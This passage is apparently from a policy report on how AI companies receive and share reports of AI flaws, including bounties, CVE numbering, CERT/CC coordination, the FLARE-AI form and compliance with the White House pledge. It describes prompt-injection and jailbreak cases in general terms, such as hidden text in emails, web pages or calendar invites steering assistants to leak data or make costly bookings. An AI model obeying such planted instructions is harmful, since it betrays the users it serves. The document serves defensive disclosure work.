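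The friction model also fits jailbreaks poorly. Oyama and colleagues assume that attackers can no longer use a bug once a researcher reports it, but a company that learns of one jailbreak may still be open to many variants. Losing a researcher could therefore matter less than it does in the model, or more if that researcher would have found a method that would let the company block a whole class of jailbreaks.

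Under its new standards, GitHub generally treats a prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give an AI tool the content that contained it, such as code from a stranger. This rule should remove many reports about unsurprising behavior. It would not clearly exclude an attack like EchoLeak, in which the victim did not choose to show the assistant the malicious email. The rule is harder to apply to an agent that decides which files and pages to read, because the user may have approved the task without seeing the content.

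## How reports reach other developers and public databases

A jailbreak or prompt injection that works on one company's model may also work on others, but a bounty report normally goes only to the company that runs the bounty. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots. CERT/CC named ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek among the services affected by the first. Reporting that jailbreak only to OpenAI would not have alerted Google or DeepSeek.

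The company that receives a report has little commercial reason to pass it on. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. OpenAI (2025) promises researchers that it won't disclose their reports to anyone outside the company except "relevant partners". Testers in the private biology bounties can't freely warn other developers either, though people who report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through Anthropic's channel can.

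### How ordinary software makers learn of shared faults

Software makers have a similar problem when many products contain the same code. Suppose 40 firms use a free library for reading image files, and a researcher finds that a malformed picture lets an attacker take over any program that opens it with the library. She probably doesn't know who all 40 firms are. She can report the flaw to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, which contacts affected makers through its online platform, VINCE, and tries to arrange when everyone publishes.

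A CVE number lets customers check whether their products have a reported fault. More than 530 organizations can issue these numbers (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026), and many are companies that number faults in their own products.

The current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on August 25, 2026. The company responsible for a product usually gets the first chance to number a fault in it. If the fault is already public and the company declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body must decide whether the fault is a vulnerability. If it is, that body has another organization issue the number. Products that are vulnerable because they share code also share one number, so all 40 firms in the example would refer to the same one. Products with similar faults in separate code should get separate numbers.

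### Where the CVE system fits AI poorly

In 2021, CERT/CC staff explored what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*). The affected product, its version, and whether the fault is fixed are usually clear for ordinary software but harder to establish for a model.

Suppose a travel company builds a booking assistant on another company's model, and hidden text on a hotel's web page makes the assistant book the most expensive room. The travel company could prevent this by asking the customer to confirm each booking, and the model's developer could train the model to ignore such text more often, so each could reasonably say the fault is in the other's product.

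The CVE rules address a similar case, in which one product is vulnerable because it uses another. If the underlying product can be used securely, each application that uses it insecurely gets its own CVE number. If it can't, the fault gets a single number. For a model that sometimes obeys hidden text, the choice therefore depends on whether anyone can build a secure application on it. Asking the user for confirmation seems secure enough for hotel bookings, but it would defeat the purpose of an agent meant to work unattended. If the organization issuing the numbers isn't sure whether a secure way exists, it should number each known vulnerable application separately.

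Models can share a weakness without sharing code. The same jailbreak could work on three companies' models because the companies trained them in similar ways. If the jailbreak counted as a vulnerability at all, it would ordinarily get three separate numbers under the CVE rules, and a fourth company would not learn from any of those numbers alone that it should test its own model.

Versions are easier to identify when customers install the software. A researcher reported a prompt injection in GitLab, a platform for managing code, through GitLab's bounty. The record listed by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response center, gives exact version ranges, including 17.7 up to but not including 17.7.4. An administrator running 17.7.2 can see that her system is affected and that 17.7.4 is not. A chatbot on the developer's own servers can change without any visible change of version. The rules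 allow a record to identify a product by date instead, but users can't choose which date's version of the chatbot they use.

It can also be unclear whether a model is fixed. CVE records can list a product as affected, unaffected or unknown. If retraining reduces a jailbreak's success rate from 80 percent to 4 percent, listing the model as unaffected would be false, but listing it as affected would not show the improvement. The CVE Program still recommends assigning a CVE number to a vulnerability whether or not a fix exists, and it lets organizations treat what remains after an incomplete fix as a new vulnerability.

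### How the CVE program and CERT/CC treat AI faults

Organizations that assign CVE numbers may not accept or refuse a fault solely because it involves AI. The fault must still meet the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, which requires a harmful effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a violation of an explicit or implicit security policy. A prompt injection that steals files meets this definition, as Microsoft accepted when it assigned EchoLeak a CVE number, but a chatbot that gives men and women different career advice usually would not.

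Jailbreaks probably fall under a rule about "inherently imperfect" detection and protection methods, although the rule does not mention them. Getting past such a method should not normally count as a vulnerability, unless the method is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. The fault that let text through after Anthropic's prototype classifiers had flagged an answer might have qualified under the second exception if the prototype had been a public product. An organization that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should assign a number, so that people can at least discuss the issue under one name.

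OpenAI assigns numbers to faults in its own products under a stricter policy, which excludes jailbreaks, false statements by models and other safety problems. It also generally doesn't number faults on its own servers, which would exclude many faults in ChatGPT. Microsoft gave EchoLeak a number even though it had repaired that fault on its own servers. If a fault is already public, the supervising body can overrule OpenAI's refusal to number it. But that body would still apply the rule about imperfect protections, so it would probably reject most jailbreaks too.

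The CVE program has been working on more specific guidance. *No CVE, No Problem*, a post by the security company Zafran, reports that a working group on AI formed in August 2024. The group was still drafting the program's position in January 2025, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). By October it had a draft playbook covering prompt injection and faults in how software loads model files. It told the CVE Board that most issues arise in the applications that use models rather than the models themselves. The group does not appear to have published a final version.

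NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues for a similar division. It holds that adversarial prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities when they affect a model, but don't fit the CVE definition. That division would suit the hotel booking, where the travel company can change its application. It is less useful when a jailbreak works directly on a developer's chatbot and the developer can only fix it by retraining the model or adding a filter.

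CERT/CC has been more willing to publish jailbreaks. Its *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) calls one a "jailbreak vulnerability", even though the harm it describes is ChatGPT producing illicit or dangerous content. CERT/CC can therefore publish a note on a jailbreak that OpenAI would not assign a number to. One note can also cover several companies, as the note on the two shared jailbreaks did, which is useful when a fault affects many models that share no code.

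It is hard to say how many AI faults have CVE numbers. *FLARE-AI* still counts only two related to machine learning, but any definition that includes prompt injection would add at least two more, EchoLeak and the GitLab fault. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, separates attacks on models from faults in the AI supply chain, and a total could differ greatly depending on whether it includes both.

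### Databases of AI incidents

Other public databases accept reports of AI failures outside the CVE program's definition of a vulnerability. The AI Incident Database collects harms reported in the news, whichever company's system was involved. The AIAAIC Repository, developed by independent researchers, covers incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. The AI Vulnerability Database takes submissions from users and sorts them under security, ethics and performance. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue also takes reports from the public.

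These databases could help a company learn that hiring tools like its own had treated women unfairly. They are less useful for preventing new harms, particularly when an entry depends on a news report. By the time a journalist has written about a harmful chatbot, other developers may have released models with the same flaw. A public database is also the wrong place to first report an attack that still works.

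### Three proposals from 2025

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed changes to how outsiders write reports, how companies receive them, and how the reports reach everyone affected. Its 34 authors included several people who had worked on the 2024 safe harbor proposal. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, explains the details.

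The first proposal was a standard flaw report, with rules of conduct for researchers. A report would identify the system, give the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies it violates. It would also include tags to help the recipient decide what to fix first. If the flaw is in a model's output, the researcher should say how often it occurs.

The second was that companies should run disclosure programs with a broad scope, including safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and could offer bounties for these flaws. Companies would promise not to take legal action unless there was evidence that a researcher had broken the program's rules. This promise is firmer than a safe harbor that lets the company alone decide what counts as good faith. Researchers should also be able to report anonymously and discuss the flaw with staff who are reproducing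 and fixing it. A company email address does not properly support this.

The third was a Disclosure Coordination Center that would send each report to the people who could act on it. These might include the model's developer, companies that build products on it, sites that host it, suppliers of training data, and government agencies. The public would receive the information after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and consider requests to extend it. No single company would then decide the timing, which matters when companies need different amounts of time.

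Contributors included employees of Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Bugcrowd. Their participation shows some interest within the industry but does not commit their employers to the proposals.

### The survey behind FLARE-AI

Longpre and several of the same contributors then helped build FLARE-AI, an open-source system for writing a report once and sending it to several recipients. Of the 12 existing reporting systems they surveyed, only three let people report anonymously. Nine have a way to make a reported issue public, and eight have a process for sharing reports with others or coordinating disclosure. Those eight include Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's security programs, but a company that has such a process may not use it to warn competitors.

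The table compares some of the forms with FLARE-AI's own. Ranges mean that the number of fields depends on earlier answers.

| Form | Systems covered | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Anthropic's | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | Google's | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI's | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
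| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A researcher reporting one fault to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would have to complete 17 or 18 required fields across the three forms. Finding out which forms exist and which rules apply is probably harder than filling them in, since many of the AI researchers consulted did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels.

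The forms also omit some information that recipients need. Only CERT/CC's and Google's include a question about whether the researcher has published the flaw or plans to do so soon. Recipients told the FLARE-AI team that they need to know this to decide how quickly to act.

Between June and August 2025 the team consulted 49 people from 32 organizations, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It asked security researchers to use early versions to report real flaws they had already found. To satisfy both reporters and recipients, the team required only six fields but allowed up to 30.

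### How the FLARE-AI form works

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions:

1. Has the flaw already caused harm?
2. Could someone with bad intent use it?
3. Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

The answers to the first two questions determine which of four kinds of report the user completes. A jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm would go in a vulnerability report, and one that a criminal has already used would go in a security incident report. If a hiring tool rejected women unfairly without anyone attacking it, the user would complete a real-world incident report. A similar defect found before anyone used the tool would go in a hazard report. "Vulnerability" is broader here than in the CVE rules because it can include a jailbreak that only produces dangerous text.

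The form also shows the usage policies of the products the user selects. FLARE-AI then produces a report that other organizations' software can process. The user can download the report without sending it, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, government agencies, coordinators and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the system named in the report and sends the report through direct software connections or to official email addresses.

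One of those connections leads to VINCE, where CERT/CC and a specialist AI response team will review incoming reports, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. If a report warrants it, they will arrange disclosure with the affected companies, and CERT/CC can issue CVE numbers and public notes. This coordination may be the most useful part of the system, because a researcher who has tested one product often doesn't know which others have the same weakness.

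FLARE-AI is voluntary, and a company that receives a report through it does not have to answer, fix the flaw or pay. A report sent to an official email address may bring only an automated reply, as Barton-Cooper's to xAI did. Early tests of the form found confusing terms and missing options, but did not measure whether it leads more people to report flaws or companies to fix them sooner. The *FLARE-AI* paper leaves those questions to future research.

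### One fault in three companies' assistants

Suppose a researcher finds that hidden text in a calendar invitation can make an AI assistant send the user's schedule to the invitation's sender. In her tests, the attack works 70 percent of the time on one company's assistant, 40 percent on a second company's and 15 percent on a third's.

With separate channels, she fills out three forms. The first company accepts her report and asks her to keep the fault confidential while it works on a fix. The second rejects the report because the attack works less than half the time. The third closes it as a model safety issue, as Anthropic mistakenly did with Rehberger's report. After two months, the first company has fixed its assistant and lets her publish. Attackers can now read about a method that still works on the other two assistants. A fourth company's assistant has the same fault, but she never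 tested it, so nobody has warned the company.

With FLARE-AI, she sends one report to all three companies and CERT/CC, noting in it that the fault has caused no known harm but that an attacker could use it. If CERT/CC takes the case, it can show the second and third companies that the same attack affects a competitor more severely. It may also contact the fourth company. The four can agree on a publication date even if they choose different fixes, such as blocking outgoing messages or removing hidden text from invitations. CERT/CC can then publish one note covering all four assistants, each of which might have its own CVE number.

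She would still have to deal with each company's bounty separately, because FLARE-AI does not pay rewards. Some bounty rules require researchers to keep a fault confidential until the company permits disclosure, so she might lose a reward if she sent the report to competitors at the same time. Asking each company for permission first would bring back much of the delay that shared routing is supposed to avoid.

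### Objections to sharing reports widely

The most obvious risk is that someone will leak an attack before companies can stop it. If each recipient independently had a 2 percent chance of leaking a report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18 percent with ten recipients and about 45 percent with 30. The 2 percent figure is only illustrative, but the risk grows with each added recipient, so a report of a dangerous attack shouldn't automatically go to everyone on a long list.

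FLARE-AI reduces one part of this risk by not storing reports centrally, so an attacker can't steal a whole collection from its server. The user also chooses the recipients. Neither measure stops a recipient from leaking a report, and a user in a hurry may send it to too many places. A better precaution is to send the report first to the affected developers and a coordinator, and later to public databases. Longpre and Appel's delayed publication would work this way. The delay probably needs a fixed limit, because companies may never completely fix a jailbreak.

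Companies may also object that a report could reveal confidential details of their safeguards to competitors. This is a good reason for a company not to forward its internal analysis, but a weaker objection to a researcher sharing what she learned by using a public product, particularly if the report only explains how to reproduce the fault. The companies had already promised, in the second White House commitment, to share information about attempts to get around safeguards. A coordinator could remove details that apply to only one company before contacting the others.

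Wider sharing could also spread bad reports. A false, machine-written report that now wastes one company's time could waste a dozen companies' time. The *FLARE-AI* paper also acknowledges that, without proper access controls, people could abuse its routing. The coordinators are already under strain. At a forum on July 30, 2026, about vulnerabilities that AI tools find in ordinary software, participants told the CVE Program (2026) about duplicates, false positives and findings with no obvious owner. A common format might make duplicates easier to detect, but someone would still have to check whether each new report is true.

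Some evidence is illegal to possess or send. If an image generator produces child sexual abuse material, a researcher could break the law by attaching the image to a report. Of the 12 systems surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance about such material on its form, although Google directs people to a separate process for reporting illegal content. FLARE-AI blocks ordinary submissions when the user answers yes to the third opening question, and directs the user to the appropriate authorities. This helps prevent people from sending copies to a long list of recipients, but the researcher may already be liable. The developer also may not learn that its model can produce such images unless the authorities tell it.

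## How far the companies have kept the pledge

The companies did not promise to publish evidence that they had kept the fourth commitment, so outsiders have had to choose their own tests. In February 2024 a researcher sent trial reports to the companies to see how well their reporting channels worked. One group later searched the companies' own documents for evidence of bounties, and another compared the disclosure rules of 264 AI vendors. A company can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

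### Trial reports in February 2024

The researcher, working in a personal capacity, looked at companies that had made voluntary commitments to the US or UK government. The test covered how each company took reports of ordinary security faults and of model problems such as jailbreaks, bias and potential for misuse. It was closer to the UK government's request for clear, publicly described ways to report model problems than to the American pledge, which is about rewards.

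Google and NVIDIA scored the full 20 points. Microsoft scored 18, as did Google DeepMind, which the researcher assessed separately from Google. Among the other July signatories, Inflection scored 16, Meta 14, Anthropic 13, OpenAI 12 and Amazon 6. Stability AI had the lowest score, 1.

A company could have earned 17 points just by listing a contact email and answering the messages it received, but only four companies scored higher than that. The researcher found every company's press contact within minutes, so the low scores probably had more to do with the companies' priorities than with difficulty.

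Companies handled security reports better than reports about models, and companies with one process for both tended to score higher. Anthropic's later rejection of Rehberger's data-leak report fits this pattern.

The test did not track whether a company paid for reports, so it can't show whether any company kept its promise to offer bounties, contests or prizes. A trial report can show whether a company answers, but not whether it would fix a serious flaw. The scores are also more than two and a half years old, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have opened new programs or channels since then.

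### Bounties in the companies' own documents

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. Two researchers independently scored each company, using only what the company had published by December 31, 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76 percent, and the whole group settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement.

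The results section of the published version of Wang and colleagues' paper gives an average score of 53.3 percent across all the commitments, though the abstract gives 54 percent and the preprint gave 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent and Apple lowest at 13.3 percent. The average for outside reporting of weaknesses was 34.4 percent, the second lowest of the eight commitments, above only the one to protect model weights.

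Two indicators covered outside reporting. One was whether the company had established bounties, contests or prizes, and the other was whether it had included AI systems in an existing bug bounty. Eight companies earned at least one point:

| Company | Established bounties, contests or prizes | Included AI in an existing bug bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Adobe | No | Yes |
| Amazon | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
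| Google | No | Yes |
| Inflection | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |

Apple, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI earned neither point, though some of them ran bounties. Apple had extended its bounty to the computing system that runs its AI features, but Wang and colleagues found that the extension did not cover the AI itself. Salesforce claimed credit for its bounty without saying that it covered AI systems. Cohere mentioned an invitation-only bounty but published too little about it to earn a point.

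NVIDIA's results differ most between the two assessments. It got a perfect score in the February 2024 test because its reporting process worked well, but it scored zero here because the researchers found no evidence of a bounty that covered its AI. NVIDIA's working channel may be more useful than a narrow bounty to someone who only wants to warn a company, but the companies had promised rewards.

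The 34.4 percent average, or 11 of 32 possible points, makes the companies' record look worse than it was. A company had to do two things for a full score, but the companies had promised to do only one or the other. If one is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept the commitment. They were all seven that signed in July 2023 and Adobe, one of the nine that signed later.

The scores are generous in another respect, because the indicators record whether a bounty exists and includes AI, but not which faults it pays for. OpenAI earned both points while its public bounty excluded harmful model output. The indicators also leave out anything a company did without publishing evidence, and everything since 2024.

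### The rules of 264 AI vendors

Piao and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, studied a much wider group of 264 vendors, taken from lists of AI products compiled by the market research firm Gartner. They checked bounty platforms, search engines and each vendor's website for its reporting rules. Most of these companies never signed the White House commitments, so the results mainly show what is normal in the industry.

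The study found no reporting channel at 36 percent of the vendors. Forty percent ran a bounty, 16 percent had a disclosure program without payment, and the rest gave only a contact address. Only 18 percent, or 48 vendors, mentioned AI risks in their rules. Among companies that provide models, about half mentioned AI and only 8 percent had no reporting channel.

Vendors whose policies mention AI disagree on which faults to accept. The table shows how many policies put each type of fault in or out of scope. These counts are more reliable than the paper's percentages, which vary slightly from one passage to another.

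| Type of fault | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---:|---:|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Google and Microsoft's preference for faults that break a security rule is therefore common in the industry. These numbers are small, however, and only 11 of the 264 vendors mentioned jailbreaks. The row for harmful or insecure output also combines different problems. It could cover both a chatbot that writes unsafe web code and one that gives dangerous medical advice, so the ten acceptances do not mean that ten companies want reports of bad advice. Piao and colleagues estimate that only 5 percent of vendors treat content safety issues such as discrimination, toxicity and misinformation as in scope.

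Eight vendors said they excluded AI faults because they wanted more evidence of impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because the fault could not be reproduced. Only two used OpenAI's argument that such faults cannot be fixed directly.

Payment was less of a problem once a vendor accepted a fault. Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public information about rewards for AI faults. Twenty priced AI faults like any others, four paid less for them than for most ordinary faults of similar severity, and nine paid more, often because the vendor counted its AI products among its core assets. No vendor's top reward for an AI fault exceeded its top reward for an ordinary one.

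Rules that mentioned AI were also more complete. About 67 percent included some kind of safe harbor, compared with 18 percent of rules that did not mention AI, and 65 percent included a commitment on how quickly staff would respond, compared with 31 percent of the others. But a safe harbor clause may cover only security research.

The vendors were slow to address AI. Researchers published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor put such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The earliest mention of AI in any of the vendors' rules dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Asana accepted reports of prompt injection in 2020. Seven companies changed their rules on AI in 2023, at least 20 in 2024, and more than 15 in 2025 up to August.

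The increase came after both the pledge and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when jailbreaks and prompt injection became widely known. Most of the vendors had made no commitment to the White House, so the pledge is unlikely to explain the increase on its own.

The survey and the work of Wang and colleagues are both limited by their reliance on published documents, because a company whose rules do not mention AI may still accept an AI report. The makers of the code editor Cursor, for instance, fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, although their policy did not mention AI vulnerabilities. Piao and colleagues also could not measure private bounties, so they may have missed some of the programs most likely to pay for jailbreaks.

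### Amazon, Meta and Inflection

Most public detail about AI bounties concerns Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The other three companies that signed the pledge in July vary in how much they have done, and the evidence for two of them is older.

**Amazon** has changed the most. By the end of 2024, its general vulnerability program accepted reports about generative AI. The rules that Piao and colleagues examined treated some problems with a model's answers as a matter of "responsible AI usage" with "no clear application security impact". In November 2025, Amazon launched a private bounty for Nova, its family of AI models, with a live event in Austin. It asked participants to look for:

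- prompt injections and jailbreaks with a security impact
- model vulnerabilities that someone could exploit in the real world
- ways the model might unintentionally help with harmful activities, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones

According to CyberScoop, the selected researchers are paid for what they find. Amazon planned to invite more researchers and some academic teams in early 2026. People outside the private program can still report potential security issues in Amazon's AI applications. But it is unclear whether Amazon would consider it a security issue if one of them got Nova to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the private bounty would not pay them for it.

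Amazon also runs a contest, which the companies' pledge allows as an alternative to a bounty. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge highlights secure AI development under real attack scenarios* (2025) reported that some university teams built AI coding assistants and others attacked them. The winning defenders built theirs on a custom model that Amazon supplied. The 2026 contest has ten teams from five countries and concentrates on agents that write software, according to the University of Washington's *Engaging the AI community through building, research, and shared learning*. The contest is useful research, but the students find weaknesses in other teams' assistants rather than in products that Amazon sells, so the private Nova bounty is much stronger evidence that Amazon kept its promise.

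**Meta** includes AI in its existing bounty. Piao and colleagues, whose evidence runs to August 2025, listed Meta among the nine vendors that most actively support AI reports. Its rules emphasized stolen models and adversarial inputs, and excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". In mid-2024 the bounty excluded jailbreaks and cases where a model helps with misuse, and there is no public sign that Meta has since begun paying for them.

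**Inflection** is the hardest to assess. It did well in the February 2024 test, and Wang and colleagues credited it with establishing a bounty, contest or prize. A year after the pledge, MIT Technology Review asked all seven July signatories what they had done, and only Inflection did not answer. Its record since the end of 2024 is unclear, including whether its bounty still runs and what it covers. The July commitments cover only models more powerful than the best ones of July 2023, so Inflection might be excused if it never released one.

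### Three readings of the promise

Whether the companies kept the pledge depends on how strictly one reads it. On the most lenient reading, any bounty that includes AI products is enough. A stricter reading requires a channel for outsiders to report unsafe behaviors, with or without payment. The strictest requires companies to pay for those reports.

In the table, "unsafe behavior" means harmful conduct by a model, such as advising a patient to stop taking her medication, even if it breaks no security rule. A reporting channel counts fully only if staff review individual reports, so a thumbs-down button is not enough. The evidence for Meta runs to August 2025, and the evidence for Inflection to December 2024.

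| Company | Any bounty that includes AI products | A channel that accepts unsafe behaviors | Payment for unsafe behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Partly: harmful assistance by invitation, security issues from anyone | By invitation |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, mainly for jailbreaks | By invitation, for universal jailbreaks in biology |
| Google | Yes | Only through feedback functions | No |
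| Inflection | Yes, in 2024 | Probably in early 2024, unclear since | Unclear |
| Meta | Yes | Unclear | No sign of it |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Not ordinarily |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes for some agent behavior, a feedback form for most other cases | For some agent behavior, and by invitation for biology jailbreaks |

If a bounty that includes AI products is enough to meet the commitment, all seven companies have met it at some point, and at least six probably still do. The pledge's text supports this reading well, but a company could satisfy it by paying for reports of ordinary web faults on its chatbot's login page and rejecting every report about the chatbot itself.

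The companies differ much more if the pledge requires them to accept reports of unsafe behaviors. Microsoft comes closest, because researchers can report most kinds of harmful output to the same team that handles security faults. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* describes a public form, announced in May 2025, for reporting universal jailbreaks of Anthropic's most advanced models. The form included a question about biological weapons that people could use to test their jailbreaks. Anthropic's disclosure policy also invited reports on "model safety concerns" generally.

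Google is the clearest example of a company that passes the lenient test but does badly on this one. It has paid more than most for reports of AI faults, but it directs reports of dangerous advice to its feedback functions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most existing channels require overly broad non-disclosure agreements, and that developers grade reports by rules outsiders cannot see. They want developers to publish how they judge the severity of a jailbreak, and eventually want an independent clearinghouse to judge it instead.

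The companies promised bounties, contests or prizes. Microsoft is willing to read reports about harmful output, but that does not reward the people who send them. The argument that an unpaid channel fulfills the pledge rests on the pledge's purpose, since a good unpaid channel can also bring in reports of problems that red-teaming missed.

No company fully meets a standard that requires paying anyone who reports a serious unsafe behavior. OpenAI's public program comes closest, because anyone can earn a reward for showing that the company's agents take certain harmful actions. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI pay for reports of some dangerous model output, but only from people they have invited or approved. None of the seven companies has a public program that clearly pays for the medication example, although OpenAI's case-by-case clause might allow it.

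A looser definition of unsafe behavior would improve the results for Google and Microsoft, but it is hard to accept because the companies' example would then have added almost nothing to an ordinary bug bounty. Google, for instance, pays for attacks in which a stranger's hidden instruction makes an assistant unlock somebody's front door. Most people would call that unsafe, but it would have qualified as a security fault anyway.

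Read literally, the promise mentions unsafe behaviors only for companies that chose a new bounty, contest or prize. According to Wang and colleagues' scores, Amazon, Google and Meta had kept the promise by adding AI to existing programs, so by the end of 2024 the text arguably did not require them to pay for reports of unsafe behaviors. Anthropic, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI had set up something new, so they would have to cover unsafe behaviors as well.

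### Criticism and defense of the companies

The main criticism a year after the pledge came from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed AI companies' safety work for the site AI Lab Watch. He said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that the wording was so vague that "even a bug bounty that excludes many issues with models arguably complies". According to the article, Google, Microsoft and Meta had bounties that technically met the commitment but excluded important safety concerns such as jailbreaks and help with misuse.

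The same article was harsher on OpenAI, listing the exclusion of model issues from its bounty among the ways companies had failed to meet their commitments. This is hard to reconcile with Stein-Perlman's remark about vague wording, since a bounty for OpenAI's products would also satisfy the lenient reading. The two judgments are consistent only if setting up a new bounty obliged OpenAI to do more. Stein-Perlman's broader point holds either way. A promise is a poor way to hold a company to account if the company can exclude the only example of a weakness that the promise gives and still arguably comply.

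The White House is partly responsible, because it accepted either of two options and companies took the easier one. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company had reached it.

The companies can also reasonably restrict who takes part in jailbreak bounties because of the cost and the danger. Those reasons do not apply to reports of bad medical advice, which do not need to be kept secret.

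The July signatories look better compared with the rest of the industry. All seven had some form of bounty for AI by the end of 2024, while more than a third of the vendors in the Edinburgh study had no way to receive reports of any kind. The seven also averaged 69 percent across all eight commitments, compared with 44.6 percent for the companies that signed in September 2023. But the July signatories include most of the largest AI developers, which would probably have had better security programs even without a pledge.

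Several companies have since voluntarily gone further than the lenient reading requires. OpenAI began paying for reports of some agent behavior that it might have rejected in 2023, and Amazon began paying invited researchers to find ways its models could help with weapons. Supporters of voluntary commitments told Transformer that such commitments were faster and more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see possible rules in practice. The later programs give this view some support, though they began more than two years after the pledge.

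It is much harder to show that the pledge caused any of this. OpenAI already had its security bounty when it signed. Google and Anthropic both presented later programs as ways to carry out their commitments. Piao and colleagues found that three of the nine most supportive vendors cited voluntary AI frameworks in their disclosure rules. But a company may cite a pledge when announcing something it had already planned. Wang and colleagues suggested that, within six months of making a commitment, companies report what they had done and whether they would have done it anyway. The White House did not ask for such reports in 2023, though Anthropic publishes a page listing the steps it has taken on each of its voluntary commitments.
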